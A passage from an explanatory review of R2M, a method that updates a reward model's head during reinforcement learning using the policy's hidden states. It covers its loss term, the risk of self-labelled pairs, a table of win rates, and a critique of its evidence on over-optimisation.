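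5. It updates the attention module and the reward head on these pairs, leaving the reward model's backbone frozen.

The loss in step 5 adds a term to the Bradley-Terry loss that is meant to separate the scores within a group, since a policy's responses become more alike over time and their scores move closer together. The term lowers the entropy of a softmax over the group's scores. But the formula standardises the scores first, so making every gap ten times larger would leave the term unchanged. It can reward only a change in the relative spacing of the scores, such as one response scoring far above the rest. If that response's score is inflated, the term makes the error worse.

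The new preference pairs carry a similar risk, because their labels come from the reward model's own scores. If it gives a nonsense response the top score, the next update trains it to score nonsense even higher relative to other responses. Huang and colleagues tested a simpler method that updates only the reward head on such pairs, without the policy's hidden states. The table shows win rates in per cent, for Llama 3 8B in the first two columns of figures and for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy in the last. RLOO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

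| Method | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.9 | 22.6 | 42.3 |
| RLOO | 28.4 | 30.2 | 75.3 |
| RLOO, updating only the reward head | 31.0 | 31.8 | 66.9 |
| RLOO with R2M, without updates | 24.4 | 27.4 | 50.6 |
| RLOO with R2M | 34.5 | 38.2 | 81.6 |

Updating only the reward head helped a little in chat but lowered the summarisation result by more than eight points, so learning from the reward model's own labels can make results worse. R2M did best on all three measures. The policy's hidden states are useful only after the reward model has been trained to use them. Without updates to the reward model, they lowered the win rates, and on AlpacaEval 2 the results were about as bad as when random noise replaced them.

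R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs from 72.3% to 78.6% during training alongside Llama 3 8B, without new human labels. The policy moved further from its starting point than under plain RLOO, but still had a higher win rate and gave shorter responses. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence of less over-optimisation. That is plausible, but a win rate at the end of training doesn't show whether the policy was better earlier. A curve of gold scores over training would be a more direct test.

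The main experiments don't include GRM. GRM and R2M act at different stages, so a developer could train a reward model with GRM's loss and then update its reward head with R2M. The quality of the frozen hidden states is especially important because R2M never changes the backbone during reinforcement learning.
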